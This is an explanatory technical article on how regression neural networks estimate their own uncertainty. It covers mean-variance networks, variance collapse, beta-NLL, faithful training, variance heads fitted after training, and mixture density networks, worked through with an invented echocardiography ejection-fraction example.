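# Predictive uncertainty in neural network regression: mixture density outputs, deep ensembles and the decision to defer to a clinician

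## What a regression network's confidence value is meant to say

Regression means predicting a number, such as a blood value or a radiation dose. A neural network for regression is a function with many parameters, which training adjusts using examples whose correct values are known. The trained network then returns an estimate for each new input. Some estimates are close to the correct value and others are far off, but the estimate alone doesn't show which. Researchers therefore try to provide a second value that indicates how large the error is likely to be. They obtain it by adding an output for the variance of the error, by having the network predict a mixture of several distributions, or by training several networks and comparing their estimates. A hospital could use this value to accept estimates with a small expected error and pass the other cases to a clinician.

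The worked example throughout is a network that estimates left ventricular ejection fraction from an ultrasound video of the heart. Ejection fraction is the percentage of the blood in the left ventricle, the heart's main chamber, that each beat pumps out. A ventricle that holds 120 millilitres when full and 66 millilitres after contracting pumps out 54 millilitres, so its ejection fraction is 54/120, or 45%. The network, its patients and all their numbers are invented, but published results from real networks for the same task give a sense of scale.

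### Two patients, one estimate

The simplest recipe gives the network a single output and penalises the squared difference between that output and the recorded ejection fraction. *Anatomically Constrained Transformers for Echocardiogram Analysis* (2025) describes a model of this kind, and Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026), in *The segmentation ceiling*, train most of theirs the same way. To see what squared error rewards, take all the patients who share one input x, write Y for their recorded ejection fractions, and suppose the network returns some number c for every one of them. The average penalty splits into two parts:

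average of (Y − c)² = variance of Y + (mean of Y − c)²

Setting c to the mean removes the second part. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the conditional mean (the average outcome among cases with the same input) as the best prediction under squared error. *GraphMDN* (2020) credits Bishop, who introduced mixture density networks, with showing that ordinary networks learn to approximate this mean. The first part, the variance, is the same for every c, and a network with only one output cannot also represent it.

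Suppose the example network returns 45% for two patients. Patient A's video is sharp, and for videos like it, the recorded values have a standard deviation of 3 points around the estimate. Patient B's video is blurred, and the standard deviation for videos like it is 8 points. An ejection fraction of 40% is one of the clinical cutoffs at which Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues test their network. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true value is below 40% is about 5% for A and about 27% for B, even though the network returns the same number for both.

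The network's average accuracy does little to help judge its estimate for one patient. One of the single-output networks that Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues trained was off by 4.08 points on average over 1,277 test videos. That figure is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the system, but much less useful to patient B. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the example of a diagnostic test, where a patient cares how reliable the result is in her own case and the average over other people is a poor substitute.

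### The predictive distribution

B's clinician lacks a predictive distribution, the set of values the ejection fraction could take given this input, with their probabilities. It is written p(y | x, D), where D is the training data. The usual simplification is to assume a Gaussian, or bell curve, which is fully determined by its mean μ, used as the estimate, and its variance σ², the square of the standard deviation σ. A and B then have the same μ but different σ. This assumption is convenient but sometimes wrong. A Gaussian has one peak, and when two quite different values are plausible, their average may be a value that hardly ever occurs. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) raises this problem with networks trained on squared error.

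A prediction interval is a range, computed from the predicted distribution, that should contain the true value with a stated probability. For a Gaussian, 5% of the probability lies below μ − 1.645σ and 5% lies above μ + 1.645σ, so the range between them is a 90% interval. Patient A's interval is 40.1% to 49.9%. Patient B's is 31.8% to 58.2%, which includes values for both a badly weakened heart and a healthy one.

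Training and evaluation also need a way to score a distribution against the single value that occurred. The negative log-likelihood does this: it is minus the logarithm of the probability density at that value, so it is low when the density there was high. For a Gaussian, leaving out a constant, it is

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first term grows when the error is large relative to σ. The second grows with σ, and without it a network could bring the loss close to zero by outputting enormous variances. Suppose the estimate is 45% and the true value is 41%. The loss is 1.99 if σ is 3 and 2.20 if σ is 8, so the narrower distribution does slightly better. If the true value is 33%, the losses are 9.10 and 3.20. Understating the spread therefore lowers the loss slightly when the estimate is good but can raise it a lot when the estimate is bad. Over many patients who receive the same σ,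 the average loss is lowest when σ² equals their mean squared error, which is why minimising L can train a network to output a sensible variance.

Negative log-likelihood mixes the accuracy of the estimate with the quality of the stated uncertainty, as Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. A network can improve its score just by estimating better, even if its confidence values are no more informative than before.

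### Noise variance and model uncertainty

Patient B's wide distribution comes from her video. The recorded ejection fraction is itself a human measurement, in which someone traces the boundary of the chamber at its fullest and at its emptiest, and readings vary more when the boundary is hard to make out. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues work out how such errors carry over. If the two volumes have independent relative errors with standard deviation s, the resulting error in ejection fraction has a standard deviation of roughly (1 − EF) × s × √2. At an ejection fraction of 45%, volume errors of 4% produce a scatter of 3.1 points and volume errors of 10% produce 7.8 points, close to the invented figures for A and B. (Errors that push both volumes the same way partly cancel, because a common factor drops out of the ratio.)

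Noise variance, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is scatter in the target that the input cannot explain. Gruber and colleagues define it as the variance of Y given x, which is the term left over in the squared error above. Ten thousand more videos from other patients would not reduce it for B.

Patient C is six years old, and every video in the training data came from an adult. Her recording is sharp, so the noise variance is small. But the training data did not constrain the network's output for a heart of this size, and a second network, trained the same way from a different random start, might return 62% where the first returned 51%. This uncertainty comes from limited training data and is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. Training on videos of children would reduce it. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) gives a similar case, a patient whose organs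 are mirrored left to right. A model that locates organs in scans ought to report high uncertainty for this patient, but whether real networks do so has to be tested.

Kompa and colleagues also show that model uncertainty can differ between two patients with similar risk estimates. They drew 1,000 resampled versions of a heart-disease dataset and fitted a logistic regression to each. The model fitted to the full data estimated the two patients' risk of heart disease at 55% and 65%. Across the 1,000 refitted models, the standard deviation of the estimated risk was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. Only the training sample changed between models, so this spread does not include noise variance in the patients' outcomes.

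A standard identity, which Gruber and colleagues use to connect the two kinds of doubt to ordinary statistics, adds up the expected squared error for one input:

expected squared error = noise variance + variance of the estimate across training sets + bias²

The last two terms belong to model uncertainty. Retraining can reveal the middle one but not the bias, which is the part of the error that every retrained network shares. If all networks trained on adults overestimate by ten points for children, their predictions will agree and all be wrong. An ideal predictive distribution would be wide enough to cover all three terms. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, write this distribution as an average over all possible settings of the network's parameters, each weighted by its probability given the training data, so disagreement among the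 probable settings widens it.

How uncertainty divides into noise variance and model uncertainty depends on the choice of model and inputs. Suppose a second camera view, which the example network does not receive, would split patients with videos like B's into two equal groups with mean ejection fractions of 40% and 50%. Each group mean lies 5 points from the overall mean, so 25 of the 64 units of noise variance come from the missing view. A network that received both views would have a noise variance of 39, or a standard deviation of 6.2 points instead of 8. But richer inputs also make the model harder to fit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that adding inputs lowers noise variance and raises model uncertainty until more data arrive. They conclude that neither is absolute, and Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention.

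Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, train networks to predict the energies of molecules. The targets come from a deterministic calculation and so contain no noise, but the networks' variance output still captures whatever variation the model has failed to explain. The paper uses the customary names for the two components of uncertainty only as working labels for computed quantities.

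Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty is useful when there is time to do something about them. Patient B needs a better scan, but that would not help with patient C, whose estimate should go to a clinician who has seen many children's hearts. Sending B's blurred video to a clinician may help less, since the clinician has to read the same blur. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede, the distinction may not be worth keeping for someone who must act on the estimate at once, because only the total uncertainty matters then.

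### Calibration and ranking quality

Confidence values can be judged on calibration and ranking quality. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed error, averaged over many cases. In Levi and colleagues' version, cases with a stated standard deviation of σ should have a mean squared error of σ². A looser version uses coverage, the share of true values inside the stated intervals, which should be 90% for 90% intervals. Ranking quality is how well the confidence values order cases from small to large error, regardless of the values' scale. A network can have either without the other, as four more invented patients illustrate. Two versions of the example network return the same estimates for them and differ only in σ.

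| Patient | Estimate (%) | True value (%) | Error (points) | σ, version 1 | σ, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60 | 61 | 1 | 7 | 0.5 |
| E | 55 | 50 | 5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| F | 48 | 55 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| G | 42 | 31 | 11 | 7 | 5.5 |

The squared errors are 1, 25, 49 and 121, with an average of 49, which is 7². Version 1 is therefore calibrated, and useless for choosing which patient needs a second look. Version 2 puts the patients in exactly the right order, but every error is twice the stated σ, and none of its four 90% intervals contains the true value. (A real check of calibration takes far more than four patients; the arithmetic is the same.)

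Doubling every σ in version 2 fixes its calibration without changing the order. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues found something similar when they added a variance output to a real ejection-fraction network. Intervals of two standard deviations either side of the prediction should cover about 95% of true values, but the network's covered 74%. Multiplying every standard deviation by a single factor, fitted on separate data, raised coverage to 93%. The ranking did not change, and the correlation between predicted standard deviation and absolute error stayed at 0.29. That correlation is modest, but even a perfect σ would give one well below 1, because a patient with a wide distribution can still fall near its centre by chance. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) describes the same effect in classification, where rescaling the confidences changes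 the calibration error but not the ranking.

Calibration can worsen while the ranking of errors improves. Tolloso and colleagues tested their networks on molecular configurations with higher energies than any in the corresponding training data. The ranking improved, but the calibration error grew about fourfold under one training scheme and about sevenfold under another.

Good calibration alone is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Version 1 achieved it with a constant. Levi and colleagues construct a predictor whose stated spread is random and unrelated to the error, yet whose intervals have exactly the right coverage at every level. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) likewise warns that a model can have correct coverage and still predict the true distribution very poorly. Formal measures of calibration differ partly in how many of these cases they rule out.

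Which property matters more depends on how the hospital uses σ. If it sends the most uncertain quarter of patients to a clinician, σ only needs to rank patients correctly, and version 2 would correctly pick out patient G. If it sends every patient whose σ is above a fixed threshold, such as 6 points, the scale of σ matters too. Under that rule, version 1 sends all four patients and version 2 sends none, not even G, whose prediction is off by 11 points. If version 2's σ values are doubled, it sends F and G.

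## Networks that output their own variance

To give patients A and B different values of σ, the example network needs a second output. Nix and Weigend proposed adding one in 1994. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, call the resulting procedure the de facto standard. ("Heteroscedastic" describes noise whose size varies with the input, and most papers on the subject have the word in their titles.)

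In a mean-variance network, shared layers turn the video into a list of internal features. One small output layer, or head, computes the estimate μ from those features, and another computes the variance σ². Some designs use two separate networks instead.

The last layer of a network can produce any real number z, but a variance has to be positive. One solution is the softplus function, σ² = ln(1 + eᶻ), which turns −5 into 0.007 and 0 into 0.69, and leaves large positive values almost unchanged. *CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which predicts properties of particles in the atmosphere, also adds a floor of one millionth. Another solution is to treat z as the logarithm of the variance, so that σ² = eᶻ. The network then outputs 2.20 for patient A's variance of 9 and 4.16 for patient B's variance of 64.

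Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, averaged over the training videos. The data include a recorded ejection fraction for each video but no correct value for σ, so the variance head has to learn from the mean head's errors.

### How hard each patient pulls

At each training step, the derivatives of the loss determine how far the two outputs move. The loss for one patient, as given earlier, is

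L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

Only the first term contains μ. The derivative of (y − μ)² with respect to μ is −2(y − μ), and dividing by 2σ² gives

∂L/∂μ = −(y − μ)/σ² = (μ − y)/σ²

Training moves against the derivative, so the estimate moves towards the recorded value with a pull equal to the error divided by the variance. (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, print this derivative without its minus sign. Taken literally, their version would drive the estimate away from the data.)

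Both terms contain σ². The first contributes −(y − μ)²/(2σ⁴) and the second contributes 1/(2σ²), which together give

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

The derivative of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood with respect to the predicted variance is zero when the variance equals the squared error. Training raises the variance when it is smaller than the squared error and lowers it when it is larger.

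Patients H and J are two more invented examples, taken partway through training. H has an unusually shaped heart. The network's estimate for her is off by 10 points, and its σ has grown to 20. J has an ordinary heart, an error of 2 points and a σ of 2. H's pull on the estimate is 10/400 = 0.025. J's is 2/4 = 0.5, twenty times as strong, although his error is a fifth of the size. If the loss were half the squared error, the pulls would be 10 and 2.

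H's variance is also too large, since her squared error is only 100. But the derivative that should reduce it is 300/320,000, or about 0.0009, so the variance shrinks slowly. If the head outputs the logarithm of the variance instead, the corresponding derivative is 0.375, though the derivative for H's estimate stays small.

### Variance collapse

Modern networks often have enough parameters to reproduce every value in their training data, including the noise. Once the error for a training patient reaches zero, the loss for that patient is ½ ln σ², which falls without limit as the variance approaches zero. Its derivative with respect to the variance is 1/(2σ²), which is always positive, so every training step lowers the variance. The derivative also grows as the variance shrinks, from 0.06 at a variance of 9 to 0.5 at 1 and 50 at 0.01.

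When σ has shrunk too far, errors on new patients produce a large loss. If an estimate is off by 4 points, the loss is about 798 with a σ of 0.1, compared with 1.99 with a σ of 3.

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that a single exact fit is enough to cause this. Discouraging the network from fitting its training data too closely doesn't fully prevent it, because even a very smooth curve can pass through one data point. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* that the loss has no finite minimum for a sufficiently flexible model.

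A milder form of the problem is much older than deep networks. Bishop and Qazaz, in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, trace it to the way variance is underestimated when it is measured around the sample's own mean. Because that mean is partly fitted to the noise, the estimate from N values is on average only (N − 1)/N of the true variance, or 75% for four values. A regression curve is much more flexible than a single mean, so it fits more of the noise.

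They tested this on 100 artificial datasets of ten points each, using a small model whose two outputs each combined four fixed curves and a constant. Maximum likelihood (the usual name for minimising the negative log-likelihood) consistently underestimated the noise. On data from the other 99 datasets, its average log-likelihood was −17.1 per point, where higher is better, even after they left out the runs with extreme values. Their alternative method estimated the noise variance by averaging over all plausible regression curves instead of using only the best one, and it reached −1.38. This averaging was easy because the curves were linear in their parameters, but it is far harder for a deep network.

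### Cases that drop out of training

Patient H's weak pull can sustain itself because her poor estimate raises her variance, which weakens her pull and keeps the estimate poor. Meanwhile, the errors of patients like J shrink, so their variances fall and their pulls strengthen. Seitzer and colleagues note that if each variance matches the squared error, the pull is one divided by the error, so the worst estimates receive the least correction.

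The effect appears even on a task that should be easy, fitting a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. The same kind of network trained on the negative log-likelihood still fit poorly after ten million. It first found roughly the best straight line and raised σ to account for the remaining error. It then began to fit the curve from the left, where the variance fell and the gradients grew, while the fit elsewhere hardly improved. Dividing by the variance has the same effect on the estimate as sampling low-variance cases more often. In these terms, the chance of sampling a given point from the poorly fitted region fell from about one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand.

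*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment closer to the case of patient C, the child. Nearly all of its 500 data points came from one interval, with a single point well outside it on each side. A network trained on squared error fitted both isolated points. The mean-variance network made a large error at one of them, raised its predicted variance there and never corrected the error. If the training data had contained one child among thousands of adults, a mean-variance network could have failed to fit her video in the same way.

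Weak pulls aren't always a fault. If H's recorded value is wrong because someone traced a blurred boundary badly, the network should not change its estimate to match it. But the loss treats a noisy record the same way as a case that the network has not yet fitted. In one of Seitzer and colleagues' tests, on predicting how a pushed object moves, a network trained with the standard loss assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the data and fitted it poorly. Those were the most important cases, in which objects interacted.

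### Features that serve only the estimate

The variance head can use only the features it receives from the shared layers. Suppose image sharpness is unrelated to ejection fraction but strongly predicts how far the recorded value scatters. If the shared layers are trained only to estimate ejection fraction, that training does not push them to retain sharpness. The variance head could then receive identical features for patients A and B, and it would have to output the same σ for both.

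Jordahn and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which one input determines the mean and another determines the scatter. They also describe a less drastic possibility, in which the features retain the information but in a form that a simple head cannot use. A linear head passes one weighted sum of the features through softplus, so the variance changes along only one direction, and it either always rises or always falls along that direction. Such a head cannot represent a variance that grows in every direction away from a familiar region.

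Their later experiments suggest that the less drastic version is more common. Variance heads attached to the last layer before the output did worse than heads attached to earlier layers. But replacing the linear head on that last layer with a small, carefully tuned network closed the gap completely on 10 of 13 prediction targets and partly on another. On the remaining two, the information may have been lost.

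### Reweighting the errors

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, beta-NLL, multiplies each patient's negative log-likelihood by σ^(2β), where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The training software treats this factor as a constant when it computes derivatives, an operation known as a stop-gradient. The factor therefore changes how strongly each patient pulls without adding a term of its own. The pull on the estimate becomes

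(y − μ) / σ^(2 − 2β)

With β at 0 this is the ordinary negative log-likelihood, and with β at 1 the variance cancels and leaves the pull of squared error. At 0.5, the error is divided by the standard deviation. For H and J that gives:

| β | Pull from H (error 10, σ 20) | Pull from J (error 2, σ 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 |

With beta at 0.5, J still has more influence, but by a factor of two instead of twenty. Because of the weighting, the beta-NLL loss no longer reflects how good the model is, so Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the ordinary negative log-likelihood.

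Beta-NLL fitted the sine curve without difficulty. On Fetch-PickAndPlace, a simulated robot-arm task, a β of 0.5 cut the typical error from 0.00163 to 0.00096, slightly below the 0.00103 of plain squared error, and also improved the log-likelihood. On 12 standard tabular datasets, however, squared error was best or statistically tied for best in accuracy on all 12, compared with seven for a β of 0.5 and five for the ordinary loss. Methods that replace the Gaussian with the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution generally achieved better likelihoods than beta-NLL. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with a β of 0.5 and say the right value depends on whether the high-variance cases are noisy or merely difficult.

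Even with β at 1, the variance head still influences the shared layers. Stirn and colleagues remove that influence as well. They multiply the derivative for the estimate by the variance, which restores the pulls of 10 and 2, and they stop the derivative for the variance from reaching the shared layers. This is equivalent to training on the sum of two losses. Half the squared error trains the shared layers and the estimate, and a negative log-likelihood trains only the variance head. With the same initial weights and order of examples, every update to the estimate is the same as in a network with no variance output. Stirn and colleagues call such a network "faithful".

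The guarantee made a difference on some of the 11 tabular datasets tested. On a naval propulsion dataset, the typical error was 0.025 standard deviations of the target for both the single-output network and the faithful one, but 0.53 for the ordinary mean-variance network. On a yacht dataset, the corresponding errors were 0.023 and 0.66.

Stirn and colleagues also report that the faithful network had the best log-likelihood, or tied for it, on all 11 datasets, but this count excludes any method whose estimates were significantly worse than the single-output network's. On the Boston housing data, the ordinary network had a much better log-likelihood than the faithful one (−2.04 against −17.4) but was excluded because its estimates were less accurate. Stirn and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also prevents a faithful network from ever estimating better than its single-output counterpart.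 Networks trained with beta-NLL sometimes do estimate better.

If the variance loss is blocked from shaping the shared layers, those layers may also lack features that the variance head needs. Jiang and colleagues train the estimate on squared error but let the variance loss shape the shared layers at a tenth of its normal strength. On their main dataset, the full method raised a standard measure of fit by 9.6% while using 45.6% fewer labelled examples. The method also included a new rule for choosing which examples to label, so these results don't isolate the effect of the loss.

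### Penalising both outputs

Reweighting changes each patient's relative influence on the fit, but the model can still fit a patient exactly and shrink the variance towards zero. Wong-Toi and colleagues address this with regularisation, adding to the loss one penalty on large parameters in the part of the model that produces the estimate and another on those in the part that produces the variance. A very strong penalty on the first part gives every patient the same estimate, and a very strong penalty on the second gives every patient the same σ. They show in the longer paper that both penalties are necessary, because if either is missing the loss again has no lower limit.

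If the penalty on the estimate is too weak, the network reproduces its training data and the variance collapses. If that penalty is slightly stronger while the variance remains almost unpenalised, the network can instead predict nearly the same ejection fraction for everyone and attribute each patient's deviation to noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues found that the change between these extremes can be abrupt, like a phase transition in physics, and they use mathematics from that field to describe it. Useful solutions lie in a fairly narrow region between the extremes. Their analysis reduces the search for this region from two settings to one, but a developer still has to train a series of networks.

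Jordahn and colleagues object that this is often impractical for very large models. They also doubt that the estimate needs constraining, because large networks can keep improving on new data after fitting their training data exactly. On this view, an exact fit doesn't harm the estimate. It makes the training errors useless for learning the variance, but errors from another source can be used instead.

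### Fitting the variance afterwards

The variance can be fitted on held-out data, where the network has not been trained to reduce its errors. According to Jordahn and colleagues, Nix and Weigend did this in one phase of training, with the estimate frozen, before a final phase that trained everything together. Stirn and colleagues criticise fitting the estimate and the variance in sequence because someone has to decide when the estimate has converged, stopping too early gives poor results, and a separate variance network has to relearn features that the first network has already learned.

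Jordahn and colleagues' version avoids the last of these drawbacks. They train an ordinary network on squared error, freeze it, and attach a linear variance head with a softplus to each of several layers. They then train each head only on held-out data, using the negative log-likelihood. The earlier layers are meant to supply information about scatter that the last layer has lost or obscured. The final prediction averages the Gaussians from all the heads, which have the same mean and differ only in variance. The next section covers mixtures whose means also differ.

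They compared this with five alternatives: a single constant variance, the ordinary negative log-likelihood, a variant that outputs the Gaussian's parameters in a different form, beta-NLL and the faithful method. The tests covered 13 targets:

- ten properties of small molecules from the QM9 dataset, with 110,000 molecules for training and 10,000 held out
- a person's age from a photograph, in the UTKFace dataset, with 19,284 images for training and 2,410 held out
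- Californian house prices, with 13,209 cases for training and 3,303 held out
- the release year of songs, with 370,972 for training and 92,743 held out

Training stopped when the estimates were best on the held-out data. To keep the comparison fair, the same data were also used to choose β for beta-NLL and to scale each competitor's variances by one fitted constant. A later section explains this correction. Each result is the average of three runs, or five for the house and song data.

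The accuracy of the estimates was similar throughout, with beta-NLL slightly ahead on most targets. On negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, the new method of fitting the variance heads afterwards had the lowest average on ten of the 13 targets, and beta-NLL had the lowest on the other three. The new method led by 0.05 or less on five of those ten targets, and by wide margins on four closely related molecular energies. On one of these, the internal energy at absolute zero, it scored −3.46 and the best competitor −2.98. This difference of 0.48 means that it gave the true values about 1.6 times as much probability density as the competitor did, on a geometric average.

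Beta-NLL outperformed the new method most clearly on house prices, scoring 0.434 against 0.519, where the faithful method also did better than the new one, at 0.494. Beta-NLL also did better on polarisability, one of the molecular properties, scoring −1.40 against −1.04, although the new method's score varied a lot between runs. Beta-NLL and the new method scored almost the same on song years.

The new method did less well on other measures. Its 90% intervals contained 94.3% of true values on average, so they were wider than necessary. Jordahn and colleagues also ranked the methods by a score that penalises both wide intervals and missed values. On average across all targets and several interval levels, beta-NLL ranked ahead of the averaged heads. A single head reading all the layers at once ranked ahead of both, but it was riskier in other tests. When the researchers used the variances to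 tell QM9 molecules from those of another dataset, the new method was better for some properties, but the ordinary mean-variance network was clearly better for the four energies.

The held-out set can apparently be small. Jordahn and colleagues cut it to 200 molecules, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, when predicting internal energy at room temperature. Their method still had a better likelihood than the jointly trained networks. Those networks needed held-out data only for one constant, so their results hardly changed with the amount of it. A hospital could collect 200 labelled videos. But the choice of this energy was favourable to their method, because it was one of the four for which the jointly trained networks had learned almost the same variance for every molecule.

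The choice of tasks is another reason for caution about ejection fraction. Ten of the 13 targets come from QM9, whose values are calculated by quantum chemistry, so the predicted variance describes only what the network failed to fit, as with the molecular energies described earlier. Estimating age from a photograph is the task closest to the running example, and there the new method's lead over beta-NLL was small, at 3.25 against 3.32.

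Its advantage is clearer when retraining is impossible. Jordahn and colleagues attached their heads to UMA and AllScAIP, two models trained on 100 million molecules, using 10,000 held-out cases for each. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.290 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.354 to −1.94 for AllScAIP, though the main comparison was only against a constant variance. Once the features are computed and stored, fitting the heads takes about an hour on an ordinary processor.

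### Right order, wrong scale

Most of the jointly trained networks' variances for molecules and photographs had collapsed before Jordahn and colleagues rescaled them. On the age task, the ordinary mean-variance network had a negative log-likelihood of 27.4, and the faithful one had 104. Multiplying all the variances by one constant reduced these to 3.37 and 3.60. For the energy of the lowest unoccupied orbital, a property of the molecule's electrons, rescaling reduced the ordinary network's negative log-likelihood from 212 to −2.28.

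Rescaling does not change the order of the cases, so much of the information about which estimates were worse must have survived the collapse. Jordahn and colleagues checked this by sorting the test molecules by predicted variance and removing the most uncertain ones step by step. For most methods and most properties, the average error of the remaining molecules fell, as it should if the ranking is informative. The real ejection-fraction network described earlier also had intervals that were too narrow before rescaling, and it looks like a milder case of the same pattern.

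The pattern has exceptions. For the four energies, the jointly trained networks' variances were nearly the same for every molecule, so rescaling them by a constant could not produce a useful ranking. The faithful network sometimes made larger errors on the molecules it marked as more certain. Even after rescaling, its average likelihood was worse than that of a constant variance on seven of the 13 targets. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that its shared layers, trained only for the estimate, had discarded information that the variance head needed. These results fit poorly with the good calibration that Stirn and colleagues reported, although they used much smaller networks.

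The larger disagreement is whether training on the negative log-likelihood damages the estimate at all. Jordahn and colleagues saw no general sign of damage. On the age task, the ordinary mean-variance network was off by 4.86 years on average and the squared-error network by 4.88. The mean-variance network was about 4% worse on the internal energy at absolute zero and about 6% better on house prices. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best. The variance starts to collapse while the estimate is still improving, so a developer who stops then gets a worse estimate than further training would give, and may blame the loss.

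That could account for some of the earlier results, but it doesn't explain the failure on the sine curve. Seitzer and colleagues trained that network for ten million updates, a hundred times as many as it needed with squared error, and the failure persisted across optimisers, settings and architectures. Jordahn and colleagues did not rerun the naval or yacht data, where Stirn and colleagues had found errors many times larger. Network size may be part of the answer. On the sine curve, larger networks tended to do better with the ordinary loss, and Jordahn and colleagues used large networks throughout. None of these groups has trained both small and large networks on the same data with both stopping rules, which would settle much of the disagreement.

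For the running example, the safest course is to train a squared-error version alongside the mean-variance network and compare their errors on held-out patients. If the mean-variance network is clearly worse, beta-NLL or a variance head fitted afterwards should recover the lost accuracy. If the two are about equal, the remaining risk is a collapsed variance, which depends on how closely the network has fitted its training data. On the house-price task, training stopped early, before the networks could reproduce their data, and Jordahn and colleagues think this is why the variances had not collapsed. Beta-NLL scored 0.449 on that task before any rescaling, better than the 0.519 scored by variance heads fitted afterwards.

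## Networks that output a mixture of distributions

A mean-variance network can widen its Gaussian for a difficult patient, but it can't add a second peak. Suppose that, among patients whose videos look like patient K's, half have recorded ejection fractions near 40% and half near 60%, because of some difference the videos don't show. Winheim, Amirkhanian and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Regression via Neural Network Ensembles*, give an unmodelled influence of this kind as one possible cause of data with several peaks. The best a mean-variance network can do for K is predict a wide Gaussian centred on 50%.

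Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, proposed a network that outputs several Gaussians and adds them together. Each Gaussian, or component, has a weight w, a centre μ and a width σ, all of which depend on the input. The predicted density of a value y is

p(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ N(y; μᵢ, σᵢ²)

where N(y; μ, σ²) is the density at y of a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². With enough components, such a sum can approximate any density as closely as desired. Each component needs three outputs when the target is a single number, so a two-component network for ejection fraction has six.

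The centres can take any value, so Bishop used those outputs unchanged. He kept the widths positive with an exponential, σᵢ = eᶻ. The weights have to be positive and add up to one. For these he used the softmax function, which exponentiates each raw output and divides by the total:

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw outputs of 1.1 and 0 become weights of 75% and 25%, and two equal outputs become 50% each. A well-trained network would give K weights of 50% each and centres of 40 and 60. If each group has a standard deviation of 2 points, both widths would be 2.

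### How training divides the cases

The loss for one patient is again the negative log-likelihood, −ln p(y | x). The logarithm cancels the exponential in a single Gaussian's density, but in a mixture it applies to a sum of exponentials, so the computer has to evaluate them, and they can be too small to represent. If K's recorded value were 10%, the exponential for the nearer component would be e^(−112.5), or about 10⁻⁴⁹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

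Working with the logarithm of each component's term avoids the problem. Leaving out the usual constant, this is aᵢ = ln wᵢ − ln σᵢ − (y − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²). If a* is the largest of these, then

ln Σᵢ exp(aᵢ) = a* + ln Σᵢ exp(aᵢ − a*)

The largest exponential on the right is e⁰ = 1, so the sum can't be zero. For a recorded value of 10%, this gives K a loss of 113.9, which is large but usable.

Bishop used Bayes' theorem to work out how much of each training case belongs to each component. A component's responsibility r is its share of the density at the recorded value:

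rᵢ = wᵢ N(y; μᵢ, σᵢ²) / p(y | x)

Suppose that, early in training, the network gives patients like K equal weights, centres of 45 and 55, and widths of 5. For a patient with a recorded value of 42%, the responsibilities are 96% for the component centred at 45 and 4% for the one centred at 55. The pull on each centre is the pull from the previous section multiplied by the responsibility, or rᵢ(y − μᵢ)/σᵢ². The pull towards 42 is therefore 0.115 on the centre at 45 and 0.020 on the centre at 55. A patient recorded at 58% pulls both centres upwards, with the stronger pull on the centre at 55, so over many cases the centres separate.

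The raw output behind each weight moves by the responsibility minus the weight, here 0.46 upwards for the component at 45. Training on patients near 60% moves it back down. Bishop showed that, at the minimum of the loss, each weight equals the component's average responsibility for that input. Each centre is then the average outcome, and each variance is the average squared distance from the centre, with every outcome counted in proportion to the component's responsibility for it.

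### The robot arm

Bishop tested the idea on a simulated robot arm with two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2. Calculating the position of the hand from the two joint angles is simple trigonometry, but the network had to find angles that would bring the hand to a given position. The arm can reach some positions with its elbow either up or down. Averaging the two solutions straightens the elbow, which puts the hand in the wrong place.

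Bishop trained the networks on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of angles. He then tested them on 1,000 further positions by calculating where the predicted angles would put the hand. The root-mean-square distance from the target was 0.0578 for the best network trained on squared error and 0.0053 for a mixture density network with two components. He also used the test positions to decide when to stop training, so both figures probably understate the error a little, but that could hardly account for a tenfold difference.

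For such problems, he recommended using the centre of the component with the largest weight. Either elbow position is correct for the arm, but K has only one true ejection fraction. An estimate of 40% would be about 20 points too low for half the patients like her.

### Reducing a mixture to one confidence value

The mean and variance of a mixture for a single target are

mean = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ

variance = Σᵢ wᵢ (σᵢ² + (μᵢ − mean)²)

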